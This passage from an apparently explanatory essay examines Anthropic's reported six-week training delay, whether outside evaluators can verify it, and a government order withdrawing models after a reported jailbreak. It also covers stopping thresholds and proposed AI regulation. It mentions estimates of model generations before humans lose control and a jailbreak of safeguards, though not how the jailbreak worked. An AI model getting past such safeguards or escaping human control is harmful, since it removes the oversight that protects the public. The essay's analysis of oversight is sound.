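These figures depend on assumptions about a kind of progress that nobody has observed, and Lifland calls the uncertainty high. The group also wants AI development to pause as soon as possible, so it may be inclined to find small measures inadequate. But it rated the 14-day wait more favourably than some other critics did. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Olle Häggström assumes that six more generations of models would pass before humans lost control. Six waits of 14 days would then gain only 84 days, even if all progress stopped during each wait.

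*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei describes six weeks as "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be half of a three-month lead. Amodei's view is compatible with Lifland's estimate if being late to market hurts a company even when its research continues. But the two claims are still in tension, because the more that research during the delay makes up for lost time, the less the delay slows dangerous capabilities and the less of its lead Anthropic gives up.

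The number of days also doesn't fully measure what the delay achieves, because the delay's main stated purposes are to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. If the new security measures stop a hostile government from stealing the model, the six-week delay could be very worthwhile even if the technology arrives only two days later. The simulation can't show whether the measures will prevent such a theft.

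### Whether outsiders can check

Tech Trenches argues that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. If the company had always planned to start in January, the public record would look the same. A reader commenting online on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) similarly suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and need the time and computers for later stages of their training anyway.

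There are some reasons to believe the company. It disclosed the delay in its October filing, before the essay, and a false statement to investors can have legal consequences. For this reason, Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic did move something. Another reader argued that an employee would probably expose a fake pause, since Amodei had announced it so publicly. Moving more than 100 people, including senior staff, to other work is also expensive and hard to fake inside a company, although outsiders can't easily count them.

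Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. This is only weak evidence that investors did not consider the delay expensive, because a major index was adding the company that day, which obliged some funds to buy its shares.

Outside evaluators could settle much of this. Anthropic has promised them access similar to an employee's, which might let them inspect the training schedule and the records of which jobs used a new model during its first 14 days. Amodei suggests that an evaluator could judge which research counts as safety work, but Tech Trenches notes that he doesn't say anyone will check the 14 days or publish a log. On his blog, thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz praises the promise but reports that evaluators at both Anthropic and OpenAI have received less access than it suggested, partly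 because the companies want to protect trade secrets.

More fundamentally, critics object that Anthropic hasn't said what would make it stop altogether. In Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the chief executive calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. This isn't a stopping rule, because no test result or incident would trigger it. Mowshowitz sees no explanation of how Amodei would discover he was wrong and act on it.

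Roger Dearnaley, another reader in the same discussion, used rough numbers to defend Anthropic's refusal to stop unilaterally. If things have an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic moves quickly, and only a 60% chance when a rival does, Anthropic would make the world less safe by dropping out. The argument depends on that gap. If the chances were equal, Anthropic's departure would do no harm and might persuade others to slow down. People who chose to work at Anthropic probably believe the gap is large, and they would find it hard to discover that it isn't. Häggström rejects the whole comparison and thinks that a company on course to destroy the world should delay doing so whatever its rivals do.

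### An outside order compared with a company's own decision

The June order shows how quickly a developer can withdraw a flagship model when it has no choice. Anthropic removed both models within hours of the letter, although it considered the letter's reasoning wrong. Participants in the valve and auction experiments could ignore their limits, and Anthropic can revise its own restrictions, but it couldn't reinterpret an export control while waiting for better evidence.

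The officials also had no launch to defend, which is the main advantage of a new decision maker, though the US government had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards beforehand. But an outsider can be biased toward stopping too early. In the earlier worked example, continuing a bad release did 4 units of harm and stopping a good one did 1, so the right threshold for stopping was a 20% probability that the release was bad. A company that counted only half the harm to other people would wait until 33%, so it would wrongly keep the model at 25%. An official who counted only half of what users lose from a false alarm would stop at 11%, and so would wrongly withdraw the model at 15%.

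A company can usually choose a more precise measure than a government, because it knows the product. Anthropic might have blocked the reported technique or restricted one kind of request while leaving the rest of Fable 5 available. The government's order concerned users' nationality, and it ended up removing the models for Americans too. But a company with many small measures to choose from may pick one that is too weak, as xAI seems to have done with Grok's image tools.

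Neither Anthropic nor the government clearly stated its conditions for resuming, though Amodei did explain why Anthropic was delaying. His proposed law would let an agency block releases, training and internal use under a well-defined procedure meant to avoid secret or arbitrary decisions. Lifland doubts that anyone can avoid disputed judgements while the science of measuring AI risk is so immature, but would still rather give the government this power than trust companies to weigh the risks of their own products. Brivael Le Pogam, an AI entrepreneur quoted by Freedom Bunker, objects that Amodei has no plan for keeping the regulator honest and that such rules favour companies that can afford many lawyers.

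A draft bill that Anthropic had promoted in Congress in the autumn set a much higher standard. According to Tech Trenches, the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a judge that a model posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. If Anthropic described the jailbreak accurately, the June order would almost certainly have failed this test. A justified order might fail it too, because evidence of an imminent disaster may come too late to prevent it. A law could instead let an agency suspend a model for a week on weaker evidence, with access restored automatically unless the agency convinced a court to extend the suspension.
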